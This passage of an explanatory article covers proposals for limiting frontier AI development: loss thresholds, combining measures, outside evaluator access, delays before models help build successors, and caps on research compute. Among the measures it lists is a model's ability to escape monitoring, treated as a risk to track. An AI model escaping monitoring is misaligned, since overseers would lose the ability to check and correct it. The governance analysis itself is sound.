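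A six-month delay is worth a lot if companies use it to make progress on safety research, and very little otherwise. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, is more pessimistic. He argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that China might steal the accumulated methods and end the pause. Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly all proposals for slowing AI, including limits on compute, create some overhang.

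### Several measures and outside evaluators

Kaplan instead proposes keeping loss as an early warning and tracking three other measures alongside it. According to 机器之心, these are the finished model's general capability, its ability to escape monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of that work people still oversee.

What a rule covers depends heavily on how it combines such measures. Suppose a limit had two conditions, a loss below 0.88 and an index score above 145. If a model had to meet both, the limit would cover neither GPT-4.5, which scored 137, nor o3, which had a loss of 0.902. If either condition were enough, it would cover both models. The American chip rule of 2022 required both of its conditions, and Nvidia avoided it by reducing only one feature.

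Measures of the finished model also come late. A company can estimate loss before a run and measure it before reinforcement learning, but it learns a model's final abilities only when the model exists. A limit on those abilities can restrict how the company uses the model but can't stop the company from having it. This is why Kaplan also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait some days before using a new model to develop stronger ones, which would give evaluators time to test it.

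Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could test the strongest internal models, which the public never sees and which matter most if AI is speeding up research. They could also recalculate the loss of a company's model on text they choose.

### Limits on research

None of these measures stops companies from finding better methods. Larsen and colleagues would favour a loss limit much more if it came with limits on research into pretraining algorithms, because less unused progress would build up. The MIRI treaty would restrict such research by law.

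Another option is to limit the compute that companies spend on research. Kaplan says that compute may still be the most important resource in AI development, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A ceiling on a single training run would leave most of that compute unrestricted. Stein-Perlman prefers a limit on research compute to a limit on loss because limiting research compute slows the discovery of new methods, not just their use.

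Such a limit needs a definition of research, and companies would have a strong reason to call their research something else. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say the simplest safe definition would count everything an AI company does. They suggest a narrower one that exempts some safety work, product development and outside use of the models. They would count doubtful cases, because they think missing work that speeds up AI is much worse than restricting some that doesn't. They would largely ignore work that needs little compute, which makes the rule easier to enforce but would miss a major improvement that researchers could find with a few small experiments.
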